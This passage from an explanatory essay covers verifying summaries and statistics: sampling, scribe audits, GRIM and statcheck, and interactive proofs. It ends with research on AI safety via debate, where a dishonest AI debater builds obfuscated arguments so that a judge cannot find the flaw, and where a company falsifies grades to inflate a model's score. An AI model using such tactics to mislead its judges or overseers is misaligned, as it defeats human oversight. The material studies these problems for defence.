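3. Someone who has not seen the summary reads the 50 transcripts and marks each as supporting the system or not.
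4. The checker calculates the share that support it, with a 95% confidence interval, and compares the interval with the summary's figure.

If 31 of the 50 support the system, the share is 62%, with an interval of about 47% to 75%, which excludes the claimed 80%. If 320 of the 400 patients supported the system, fewer than 0.3% of random samples of 50 would contain 31 supporters or fewer. Either the summary is wrong or its author counted support by a looser rule.

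The sample is much more useful for rejecting the 80% figure than for estimating the true one, because the interval is wide, running from about 189 patients to 301. Estimating the true percentage to within five points would take about 190 transcripts.

The same 50 transcripts can reveal what the summary left out. If 40 of the 400 patients made a complaint that the summary doesn't mention, the sample is almost certain to include at least one of those patients. If only four did, the sample will miss all four more often than not.

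A checker who reads the right transcripts still has to notice that something is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges can do this for scribes, products that draft a clinical note from a doctor's conversation with a patient. The researchers built 500 pairs of notes that differed by one error, which was a removed fact in 298 pairs and an addition or alteration in the other 202. Judges of eight designs read the transcript and scored the notes. On a scale where guessing earns 0.5, they achieved 0.79 to 0.94 at ranking the flawed note lower when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

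Rewording the instructions or taking votes did not make the judges usable. Performance improved when the system first listed the facts established in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Such a list works much like the markers that helped models find missing lines in AbsenceBench. One version that ran the steps separately flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete notes. A single prompt covering the same steps flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the complete ones.

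Even the better version therefore passed nearly two-thirds of the incomplete notes, so a pass is weak evidence that nothing is missing. Both versions failed when the removed fact also appeared elsewhere in the note. People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors in which doctors caught omissions about as often as objective errors.

### Checking some items more than others

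A simple random sample can include too few members of a small group to support conclusions about that group. If 40 of the clinic's 400 patients have no smartphone, a random sample of 50 will include about five of them. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the population into groups and drawing a random sample from each.

The checker might draw 25 patients with smartphones and 25 without. Suppose 15 of the first 25 support the system (60%), compared with five of those without smartphones (20%). The estimate for all 400 patients weights each group by its true size:

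0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56%

Without weighting, the 20 supporters among the 50 would give a skewed figure of 40%, because patients without smartphones make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the population. Separate figures for the two groups also show a difference that an overall percentage would hide.

Claims can be divided in the same way, by how much harm an error would do. If a medical report has 100 claims and eight of them are doses or warnings, the checker can examine all eight and a random ten of the other 92. If the checker finds no errors, the eight important claims are correct unless the checker misread a source, and the checker can be 95% confident that no more than 22 of the other 92 are wrong. The eight important claims can't count towards the random ten, because the checker chose them on purpose. For the same reason, a checker who picks the ten most suspicious claims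 and finds five wrong can't conclude that half of the report is wrong.

### Three scribes, 565 notes

The scribe researchers also tested three commercial scribes in *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). They put the same 142 consultations through each one and checked all 565 resulting notes. The consultations were recordings, simulations or scripts, so no real patients were involved.

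Claude Opus 5 read every note twelve times, with instructions to look for a different kind of error on eleven of the readings. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then separately reviewed each of these, with instructions to reject any they could defensibly reject, and a third model settled disagreements. The reviewers upheld 618 findings, which affected 177 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

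This census covered omissions as well as errors in what the scribes wrote. Omissions made up 23.1% of the findings and affected 15.4% of the notes. In one consultation, the doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note recorded the advice and not the diagnosis. Wrong statements made up 33.5% of the findings and additions 29.3%. Two of the products wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations.

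Because the researchers had counted failures in every note, they could check how closely a sample would match the full count. They drew a stratified sample of 115 notes, about a fifth of the total. Under the original rules, 27.8% of these contained a failure, with an interval of 20.5% to 36.6%. That is close to the rate in the full count, but Fox and colleagues warn that a sample of this size could not distinguish two products whose failure rates were ten percentage points apart.

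They then had Claude Opus 5 review the sample's 1,295 possible errors again, this time keeping anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. It upheld 79.0% of them, compared with the 9.3% it had upheld when working alone under the strict instruction, and the share of notes with a failure reached 96.5%. As with the disputed labels in the Redgrave study, a larger sample would not remove this difference, so anyone who samples a summary has to decide what counts as a fault before they start counting.

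Under the strict rule, the reviewers upheld 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions, because they could settle a suspected fabrication by checking the transcript, while a suspected omission required them to judge what the note should contain. This helps explain why earlier human audits found that omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors.

Two clinicians, one of them an author, checked a random sample of 33 upheld findings and agreed with 32. But they also judged all 13 rejected findings they saw to be genuine. The strict count may be too low, or clinicians may tend to accept any reported error they are shown.

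### News answers

An AI assistant's answer to a news question is often a summary of several articles. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in May and June 2025. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, followed by accuracy problems at 20%.

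The study's closest measure of omission is a rating for context, which covers whether an answer gives a non-expert enough information and the relevant perspectives. Journalists found significant problems with context in 14% of the answers. This figure can't be compared with the scribe census because the journalists rated each answer as a whole rather than counting the facts missing from it.

The EBU describes a Gemini answer about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute as a one-sided selection of quotations and claims. The answer relied partly on a satirical radio segment, and the journalist who rated it found "zero context, nothing". Gemini had also altered one of the quotations, but correcting it would not have supplied the missing perspectives. Markowska (2026) describes a Polish repeat of the EBU study, which gave similar results, in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości.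 Analiza PBC*.

### Thirty papers per step

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to conduct a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many experiments, on how well people and generative AI work together. The agents screened the titles and abstracts of 15,495 papers, passed 2,403 on for full reading, accepted 420 and extracted 1,955 results. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the experiments that also tested AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

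The researchers checked 30 papers at each of three steps: screening, full reading and extraction. They call this a "sanity check" because the sample was small and they did the checking themselves. An agent built on a different company's model also checked 30 random papers per step. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions after full reading, and it found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes.

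That last result covers only errors in what the system wrote down. If an auditor checks 30 papers and finds no errors, the exact 95% upper limit on the share of papers with a wrong number is 9.5%. About 40 of the 420 papers could therefore still contain one, even if the auditor never misses an error. A few such mistakes may change an average only slightly. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed 49 outlying experiments out of 451, the benefit of adding AI fell only from 0.53 to 0.45.

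They did not estimate how many eligible papers the system missed, and a sample of 30 could not have ruled out a large number. Screening rejected 13,092 papers, so a sample of 30 from the whole list would include about 25 rejected papers. Even if all 25 rejections were correct, the upper limit on the share of wrong rejections would still be 11%, or nearly 1,500 papers. Of the papers the agents read in full, only 17% qualified. If the wrongly rejected papers qualified at the same rate, about 260 would be missing from a meta-analysis of 420. The true number may be far smaller.

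Some evidence may never have reached the list, because researchers often leave disappointing results unpublished. *Generics in science communication* (2026) warns that language models may not allow for this when they summarise several studies. AutoAnalysis tested for it and found that smaller experiments reported larger benefits from AI, which could mean that small experiments with poor results went unpublished. A standard correction for missing experiments added none, but Vaccaro and colleagues say this can't fully settle whether any are missing.

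## Can a statistical claim be checked without repeating the study?

A checker can sometimes show within minutes that a published statistic is wrong. Confirming that one is right is harder and usually requires the underlying data or a new random sample.

Suppose a language school's brochure says that pupils rate its lessons 4.37 out of 5. A checker can ask whether the school's survey report contains that number, whether the pupils' answers average 4.37, and whether those pupils are typical of the school. A quotation from the report can settle only the first question.

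### Recomputing the number

If the school publishes the answers, anyone can recompute the average. For a more complicated analysis, the checker also needs the researchers' program, because the text may not mention every choice they made, such as which outliers they dropped. If a rerun gives a different number, the report, the data or the program contains an error. A matching number shows only that this program produces it from these data. The average will still match if the school deleted the angry replies before publishing the file.

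Many researchers share neither data nor code, but readers can still check their published numbers for contradictions. The GRIM test (short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means") detects averages that no set of whole numbers could produce. Suppose a brochure reports an average rating of 4.37 from 18 pupils, who each gave a whole number from 1 to 5. The ratings add up to a whole number, so the average must be a whole number divided by 18. A total of 78 gives 4.33 and 79 gives 4.39, so no total gives 4.37. The brochure is wrong about the average, the number of pupils or the way they answered.

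*The GRIM Test* describes a trial on 260 recent articles from leading psychology journals. The test could be used on only 71 of them, and 36 of those appeared to contain at least one impossible average.

Passing the test is weak evidence that an average is right. With 18 pupils, only 18 of every 100 two-decimal averages are possible, so a random number would fail 82% of the time. With 50 pupils it would fail half the time, and with 100 or more it would never fail. If the school averaged five answers from each pupil, 18 pupils would count as 90. A correctly calculated average of invented ratings always passes.

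A program called statcheck looks for similar contradictions in p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below .05. Psychologists normally report the p-value with a test statistic and the degrees of freedom, which depend on the sample size. Software can recalculate the p-value from those two numbers.

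*The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) gives the example "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05". A statistic of exactly 2.0 gives a p-value of .055, which is above .05. But the 2.0 may be rounded down from nearly 2.05, which would give a p-value just below .05, so statcheck accepts the result.

The program searched 30,717 articles from eight journals and found 258,105 results it could read, in 16,695 of the articles. About half of those 16,695 articles had at least one p-value that did not match its statistic, and in one in eight, a mismatch changed whether a result counted as significant. The rates for individual p-values were much lower, at 9.7% for any mismatch and 1.4% for one that changed significance, according to *Research practices and statistical reporting quality in 250 economic psychology master's theses*. Half of the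 articles had eleven or more results, each of which could contain an error.

Statcheck also misses results and raises false alarms. In 49 articles already checked by hand, it read only 67.5% of the results, because it skips most tables and anything outside a standard format. It flagged 7.2% of the p-values it read, while the manual check had found errors in 4.3%. Some of the extra flags were on p-values that had been legitimately adjusted for running many tests, which the program does not recognise. Even when a flag is right, a reader without the raw data often can't tell which of the three numbers is wrong. The three numbers can also agree when the study was badly designed.

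### Who is in the data?

A sampling frame is the list or source from which researchers draw a sample, and a random sample represents only what is in the frame. Nuijten and colleagues checked every result in their frame, so their figures have no sampling error. But the frame included only results in a standard format, from the web-page versions of articles in eight journals. One social psychology journal supplied 39% of them.

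Their summary nonetheless refers to "half of all published psychology papers" that use such tests. Other samples gave different rates. *Statistical Reporting Errors and Collaboration on Statistical Analyses in Psychological Science* reports errors in 63.0% of articles across six journals, but in only 23.8% of those in the *Journal of Applied Psychology*, one of the six. In *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy*, the rate was 38.7% across 173 articles.

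Even with a complete frame, a survey can be wrong if the people who answer differ from those who don't, which is a form of selection bias. Suppose the language school writes to all of its 1,000 former pupils, 600 of whom were satisfied. Half of the satisfied pupils reply, but only a fifth of the others do. The school receives 300 happy replies and 80 unhappy ones, and reports that 79% were satisfied when the true figure is 60%. With ten times as many pupils replying at the same rates, the school would still report 79%.

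The remedy, like the elusion test, is to sample what was left out. The school could telephone a random 62 of the 620 former pupils who didn't respond to the survey, and keep trying until all 62 answer. If 30 are satisfied, an estimated 300 of the 620 are, which brings the total to 600 of 1,000. That figure describes only this school's former pupils. Applying it to another school, or to next year's pupils, requires a separate reason to think the groups are alike.

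### Statistics from AI-labelled data

Researchers now often have a language model read thousands of documents and record a fact about each, then calculate statistics from these labels. The model makes mistakes, and labelling more documents repeats them. A small random sample labelled by people can correct the result. This method is called prediction-powered inference, and Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, credits it to Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023). For a simple percentage, it works like this:

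1. A model labels 100,000 job postings and marks 8% of them as remote.
2. People read 1,000 of the postings, drawn at random. They find 60 remote jobs that the model missed and 5 on-site jobs that it marked as remote.
3. In the sample, the model's count is therefore too low by 55, or 5.5 percentage points.
4. The researchers add 5.5 points to the model's figure for the whole collection, which gives 13.5%.

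The 95% margin of error is about 1.5 points, compared with 2.1 points if the researchers used only the 1,000 human labels. A worse model would widen the margin, but the estimate would still be right on average as long as the sample is random and the people label it correctly.

The error in a percentage depends only on the balance between false positives and false negatives. When researchers relate the labels to something else, such as pay, the result also depends on which documents the model mislabels. Farahat analysed 35,618 LinkedIn postings that a small language model had labelled as remote or not. Remote jobs paid about 9% more than similar on-site jobs according to the raw labels, and about 15% more after correction.

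The usual check on such labels measures only their precision, and it would have revealed no problem. The model wrongly labeled fewer than 1% of on-site jobs as remote, and most of its apparent false positives were remote jobs that employers had entered incorrectly. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those paid about 8% more than similar ones it caught. It tended to catch short postings that mentioned remote work at the top and to miss long ones that mentioned it once, and employers write longer postings for better-paid jobs.

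Each of these misses distorts the comparison twice, because it takes a well-paid job out of the remote group and puts it in the on-site group. When Farahat kept the number of misses the same but chose them at random, about two-thirds of the bias disappeared. Removing the misses eliminated the bias, while removing the false alarms left it unchanged.

Farahat sorted the postings into ten groups by how likely the model was to mark them as remote, given the industry and type of job. The table shows the lowest and highest groups, using the employers' own entries as the standard. The last two columns give the extra pay for remote jobs.

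| Group | Remote jobs caught | Remote jobs missed | On-site jobs marked remote | Extra pay, employers' entries | Extra pay, model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote work rarest | 16 | 44 | 10 | 52% | 15% |
| Remote work most common | 660 | 743 | 50 | 5% | −4% |

Rerunning the original calculation on the same labels would give 9% again. Adding more postings would not help either, because it would shrink the margin of error around the wrong number. In 200 resamples of the same size, the 95% confidence interval from the raw labels never included the true figure.

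Finding misses takes a lot of reading because they are scattered among the many unmarked postings. In the group where remote work is rarest, 100 random unmarked postings would contain about one miss. Farahat therefore sampled marked and unmarked postings separately within every group. Farahat also hid the pay from the readers. The judgements of a person who could see the pay changed with it about three times as steeply as the readers' did, but Farahat calls this difference suggestive rather than conclusive.

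This is one dataset, and an AI assistant first read the audited postings before Farahat checked its decisions. The lesson about misses also depends on the missed postings being unusual. If a model's mistakes are random and the category is rare, false alarms cause most of the error. A pilot audit of both marked and unmarked postings can show which is the case.

The corrected 15% also may not generalise to all jobs, because the standard calculation gives more weight to the smaller group, here the remote jobs. Farahat estimates the pay gap at about 13% to 14% for jobs that are already remote and 22% to 23% for those that are not. Anyone predicting what would happen if more jobs went remote needs the higher figure and a reason to believe that remote work causes the difference.

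### Questioning someone who has all the data

Sometimes a company holds the complete data, while a checker can sample only a few records. In an interactive proof, the checker questions the company without trusting its answers. A true claim should nearly always pass, and a claim that is far from true should nearly always fail, whatever the company says. Unlike a judge in debate, the checker has no opponent of the company to point out lies, so it must catch them through its own questions.

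Suppose an online shop with N = 1,000,000 products makes a claim about how many different products its customers buy (the support size) or how evenly their purchases are spread (measured by entropy). To estimate either alone, a checker needs nearly N random purchases, because most products sell too rarely to appear in a small sample. If the shop answers the checker's questions, about √N purchases are enough, which is 1,000 instead of 1,000,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

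*Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (Chiesa and Gur, 2017) began this line of research. In its general method, the shop sends a table of every product's share of sales, and the checker tests the table's accuracy with about √N purchases but still has to read a million entries. *Verifying The Unseen* (Herman and Rothblum, 2022) shortened the messages to about √N as well, for properties such as support size and entropy that do not depend on which product is which. However, its method required an impractical amount of computing from an honest shop. *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties* (Herman and Rothblum, 2023) reduced the shop's work to about N steps.

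The checker can estimate the shares of the best-selling products directly from a sample. For the rest, the method works as follows:

1. The checker flips a secret coin for each entry on a list. On heads, the entry is the product from a random real purchase. On tails, it is a decoy, picked at random from the catalogue.
2. The checker sends the mixed list to the shop.
3. The shop gives each product's approximate share of sales, or says that it never sells.
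4. The checker compares the answers for decoys and real purchases. No product from a real purchase may have the answer "never sells". The stated shares also imply how many products sell. If every purchased product supposedly has two sales in a million, there must be 500,000 such products, and half of the decoys should have the same answer.
5. The checker draws a fresh set of purchases and counts how many are of products from the first set. The stated shares imply how many such repeats to expect.

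Suppose the shop claims that 500,000 products sell equally often, when only 250,000 do. With 10,000 purchases in each set, its answers imply about 200 repeats, but the checker finds about 400. If it claims 125,000 products instead, twice as many decoys as expected will be products that sell. To hide this, the shop would have to say "never sells" about some of those decoys, but it can't tell them from real purchases. Each time it says "never sells" about a product that sells, there is an 80% chance that the product came from a real purchase, which exposes the lie.

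Counting repeats alone would not be enough. If half of all sales were spread over 500,000 products and the other half over about 71,000, repeats would be as common as if 250,000 products sold equally well. The decoys would reveal that far more products sell. Constants also matter in practice, because with only 1,000 purchases in each set, the checker in the first example would have to tell four repeats from two.

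No method of questioning can check these quantities with many fewer than √N questions. With 100 purchases, a checker would almost never see a repeat, whether sales were spread evenly over a million products or half a million. A dishonest shop could therefore give the same answers in both cases, and the checker would have no grounds to object.

*How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (2024) extends the approach to more general properties. Its guarantee holds only against a company that cannot break a standard cryptographic tool.

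### Privacy and several provers

The shop must not learn the coin flips. If the checker's messages can contain only public random numbers, the best general method needs about N^(2/3) purchases, or 10,000 for this shop, according to *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (Du, Tankala and colleagues, 2026).

Sending the list also gives the checker's records to someone the checker does not trust, which would be a serious problem for medical records. Du and colleagues study checkers who use differential privacy, which adds enough randomness that no single record much affects what the other side sees. When the protection is strong, secret coins bring no real advantage in protocols with one question and one answer. For 1,000 records, and leaving constants aside, "strong" means that one record can change the probability of any message by about 3%. Secret coins help if the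 protection is so loose that one record can change that probability a thousandfold. Because of an error, the paper's November version withdraws an earlier claim about private protocols that rely on limits to the company's computing power.

*Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that wants to sell a dataset. It says that expecting a buyer to already have √N records from the same source is often unrealistic. But a buyer rarely wants proof that the data are evenly spread, and it is much easier to verify that they are far from evenly spread. The paper shows that a seller can prove this to a buyer who draws a number of records that does not grow with N.

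A guessing game shows why this is possible. The buyer secretly picks either a real record or a random entry from the list of categories, sends it to the seller, and asks which it is. A seller who knows the data will guess right well over half the time if they are far from even, but nobody can do better than chance if they are perfectly even.

Canonne and colleagues also allow several provers. Two sellers who each know only their own dataset can prove to a buyer that the two are very different, and the buyer again needs only a fixed number of records. A buyer working alone would need about N^(2/3). Extra sellers don't help with the original problem of verifying that data are evenly spread, which still takes about √N records even if several sellers hold the same data.

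A checker with more control over the sampling can use fewer records. *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles* (Biswas, Bun and colleagues, 2025) lets the checker request random records from any subset of categories. Du and colleagues note that the number of samples then grows only as a power of the logarithm of N.

### Where the samples come from

All these guarantees assume that the checker's samples are independent draws from the distribution in the claim. If the shop picks the 1,000 purchases, it can pick ones that support its claim. Even a random sample of its sales records shows nothing about people who shop elsewhere.

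*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) applies interactive proofs to the test scores that companies claim for their AI models. Verifying a score to within two percentage points takes on the order of 2,500 fresh test cases, but the checker needs to grade only about 50 of them. In the simplest version, the company grades all 2,500 and the checker regrades a random sample. To raise the score by two points, the company must falsify at least 2% of the grades. Fifty random checks would catch at least one false grade 64% of the time, and 150 would do so 95% of the time.

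This saves a lot of money if an expert has to grade each answer, but the two sides must grade almost identically. The guarantee holds only if the margin is more than twice the average difference between their grades. With pass-or-fail grades and a margin of two percentage points, they must disagree on fewer than 1% of cases, far fewer than the lawyers in the Redgrave dispute did.

The checker still needs 2,500 fresh cases even if it can question the company, unless the true score is close to 0% or 100%. Couteau and colleagues acknowledge that fresh, independent samples of real use are very difficult to guarantee. Computer-generated test cases are easier to control, because the company and the checker can run the same generator from a starting number that neither chose, such as a lottery result. The checker then needs only about 50 cases, but the score measures how the model handles generated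 questions, which may differ from what its users ask.

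## What does a failed search for counterexamples show?

A checker who questions a company alone has to catch any lie, and it is often easier to leave the search to someone who gains by finding one. Suppose an atlas publisher claims that the index lists every town on the maps, and offers £100 for each town it omits. A reader may spend weeks finding an omission, but the publisher can check it by looking at one spot on a map and one page of the index. If many readers look and nobody claims the prize, the index is probably complete. An unclaimed prize is not evidence of completeness if nobody had heard of the offer.

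The philosopher Karl Popper based his account of science on the fact that a single counterexample can refute a general law. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), he called a law "corroborated" if it survives attempts to refute it, and the degree of corroboration depends on how severe the tests were. Popper denied that corroboration makes a law more probable, whereas under Bayes' rule it can, but on both views surviving an easy test counts for little.

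The severity of a search depends on the opponent's ability, motivation and access. Suppose the index omits one town. An opponent who has 60% of the maps, is motivated to read only half of those, and notices 90% of the omissions on the pages read has a 27% chance of finding it. If the claim was 50% likely to be false beforehand, this opponent's silence lowers that only to 42%. If the same opponent had all the maps and enough reason to read them all, silence would lower it to 9%.

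The prize would be pointless if the publisher claimed only that the index "usually" lists a town, because one missing town would not refute that claim.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems with such an opponent. Their basic game has four steps:

1. Two AI systems see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
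3. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting.

In their example, two systems, Alice and Bob, debate where to go on holiday. Alice answers "Alaska". This contains an absence claim, that no better destination exists, which the judge could not check without considering everywhere else. But Bob has a reason to name somewhere better, and then the judge only has to compare two places. Bob names Bali, Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind.

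The judge hears only one line of argument, so most of what could be said about Alaska or Bali never comes up. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that Alaska was not the best answer. If Bob can't name a better place at the start, Alice's answer stands, but this shows only that Bob couldn't find and defend a better destination.

### Questions without a short proof

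Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the study of how much computing a problem requires, to show how much an opponent could add. They replace the human judge with a program H that gives a quick yes or no. Without an opponent, Alice can establish claims of the form

∃x H(q, x)

which means that for the question q there is some x that the judge accepts. Here x is a short proof, such as the opening hours of one pharmacy. These questions make up the class NP. If Bob may reply, the form becomes

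∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

Alice must now name an x that survives every possible reply y, as "Alaska" has to survive every rival destination. Each extra round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE includes questions with no short proof, but nobody has proved it.

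For example, suppose Alice claims that there are 82,035 prime numbers below 1,048,576, when there are actually 82,025. The judge can't count them all but can test whether a single number is prime. Alice must say how many primes are in the lower half of the range, which also fixes her figure for the upper half. Her two figures add up to the wrong total, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob picks a half with a wrong figure. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After twenty halvings, one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

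The same method could settle the earlier claim that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia's articles about plants contain the word "foam". If there were 500,000 plant articles, halving the list nineteen times would leave one article for the judge to read. Both sides would have to agree on the list, and Bob would have to know how many articles in each half contain the word.

Debaters can easily know the count for the primes or the word "foam", but the theorem assumes they have unlimited computing power for every question. Irving and colleagues therefore call these arguments only analogies. The judge must also eventually be able to see the disputed item, so debating whether a coin landed heads is not useful if the coin stays hidden.

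### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates they had run with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, though neither could find the mistake. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number chosen so that finding its prime factors would take an impractical amount of computing. A quick test shows that the number has factors without revealing them. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, because there is no prime factor below some number X and none above it. At least one of these two absence claims is false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which.

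Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, since the honest debater could explain why factoring is much harder than the test. They were more worried by their debates on physics problems, such as one about an iceberg's motion, where honest arguments looked much like dishonest ones. An honest argument could already have about thirty statements when less than half of it was written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a statement to decide correctly.

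A dishonest debater can build such an argument by repeatedly adding a related claim that sounds reasonable, would support the false answer, and has about a 50% chance of being true if that answer is wrong. After many repetitions, several of the claims are probably false, but the debater doesn't know which.

An honest opponent who can't find the flaw in an argument can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument, so the judge learns little when an opponent fails to name a flaw. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if checking random parts of it would probably expose any fatal problem. If one bad step among 1,000 can ruin the argument, 20 random checks have a 2% chance of finding it. If the conclusion fails only when at least 200 steps are bad, 20 checks have about a 99% chance of finding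 one of them.

### Two newer forms of debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side can win with a manageable (polynomial) amount of computing, even against a liar who uses exponentially more. The protocols also cover AI systems that behave partly at random, unlike the original method for checking long computations.

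The drawback of this method is that the debaters must write out the whole argument in steps that a human could judge. For a programmer, this means documenting how and why every piece of the code works. A debater could no longer just assert that RSA-2048 has no factor below X, but the method also excludes an honest debater who is right for reasons too long to write out.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to avoid writing everything out. The opponent no longer has to find the flaw. Leaving out an opening step that scores the initial answer, each round goes as follows:

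1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into a few subclaims that together support it.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The debate moves to that subclaim, which Alice splits in turn. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

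Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she correctly says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and loses if she gets this wrong. Suppose that a number is the product of two different primes, and Alice claims that it has no factors. She splits the possible values of the smaller factor into four ranges and claims that each is empty. Bob correctly says that exactly one of these claims is false, and gives each a 75% chance of being true. Alice's conclusion requires all four to be true, so by Bob's estimate it is false. If she picks a range at random and says that 75% is too low, she gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the rest of the time, for an average of zero. She can expect to gain only if she knows more than Bob about where the factor is.

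Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities good enough to deny Alice any significant gain of this kind, using little more computing than she does. But Alice has to split her claims into very few parts at a time, because under their formula, going from three subclaims to ten multiplies the upper limit on Bob's computing by about seven million.

An honest Alice now finds it harder to win, because Bob can attack a correct argument by casting a little doubt on each part. She is therefore guaranteed to win only if her argument is stable. A split into subclaims is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong.

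Their example is the aggregate claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. Suppose two-thirds do. Overturning that majority would require discrediting a quarter of the favourable studies. A 25% doubt about each favourable study is therefore the smallest that can make the conclusion certain to fail, so ρ is 4.

Absence claims are much less stable. If a town has 100 pharmacies, a 1% doubt about each is compatible with "none opens on Sundays" being certainly false, because exactly one might open without our knowing which. Splitting the claim into all 100 pharmacies at once gives a ρ of 100. Halving the list repeatedly lowers ρ to 2 but takes more rounds, and the reward guaranteed to an honest prover is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the splitting. For a list of a million items, d is about 20, so the guaranteed reward is about one two-millionth of the most that Alice could win in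 the last round, which would be hard to notice in training.

Stability affects only whether the method accepts true claims. If an argument is unstable, an honest Bob can still defeat a false conclusion, but the method may also reject a true one. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three of the paper's authors later found and fixed the error.

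### What a critic adds in practice

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known answers. A stronger model proposed a solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In one condition, the judge heard only the proposer defend its solution. In the debate condition, a second copy of the stronger model acted as critic, decided whether it agreed with the solution, and argued for its view.

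The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which averages F1 for right and wrong solutions. The last two columns show how often the judge had done its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
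| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

One programming task asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposer's program rejected an input only if s was less than n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs and accepted the program. After a critic gave the correct minimum and a failing case, the judge worked through n = 3 and s = 3, found that the sum must be at least 5, and rejected the program.

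A good counterexample is useless if the judge doesn't check it. In another task, the critic correctly said that a program failed when n was 0. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special case for zero, and accepted the program.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later replies, the scores on the three successful pairings did not change significantly, and the verdicts stayed the same in 94% to 99% of cases. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, also found no significant effect from the number of turns in a small experiment with 100 school mathematics questions. They suggest that the questions may have been too simple for longer debates to matter. A single failing input can end an argument about a program, but the prime-counting debate needs all twenty rounds.

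Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring this advantage on a small labelled sample before relying on a critic. They tested only five pairings, and one of the gains shrank when they simplified the judge's instructions. Their tasks had answers that a program could check, and they did not train any model on the improved verdicts.

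### Detecting a flaw and locating it

A judge can use a counterexample only if the opponent states it. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could identify and describe errors in long solutions, using a dataset in which experts had marked the errors. Each model classified solutions as correct or flawed and described any error it found. Another model compared the description with the expert's. The table gives the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three of the datasets.

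| Dataset | Flawed solutions called flawed | Correct solutions called flawed | Flawed solutions in which it named the right error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 92% | 42% | 65% |
| University-level theorems | 95% | 32% | 64% |
| Medical exam questions | 79% | 5% | 54% |

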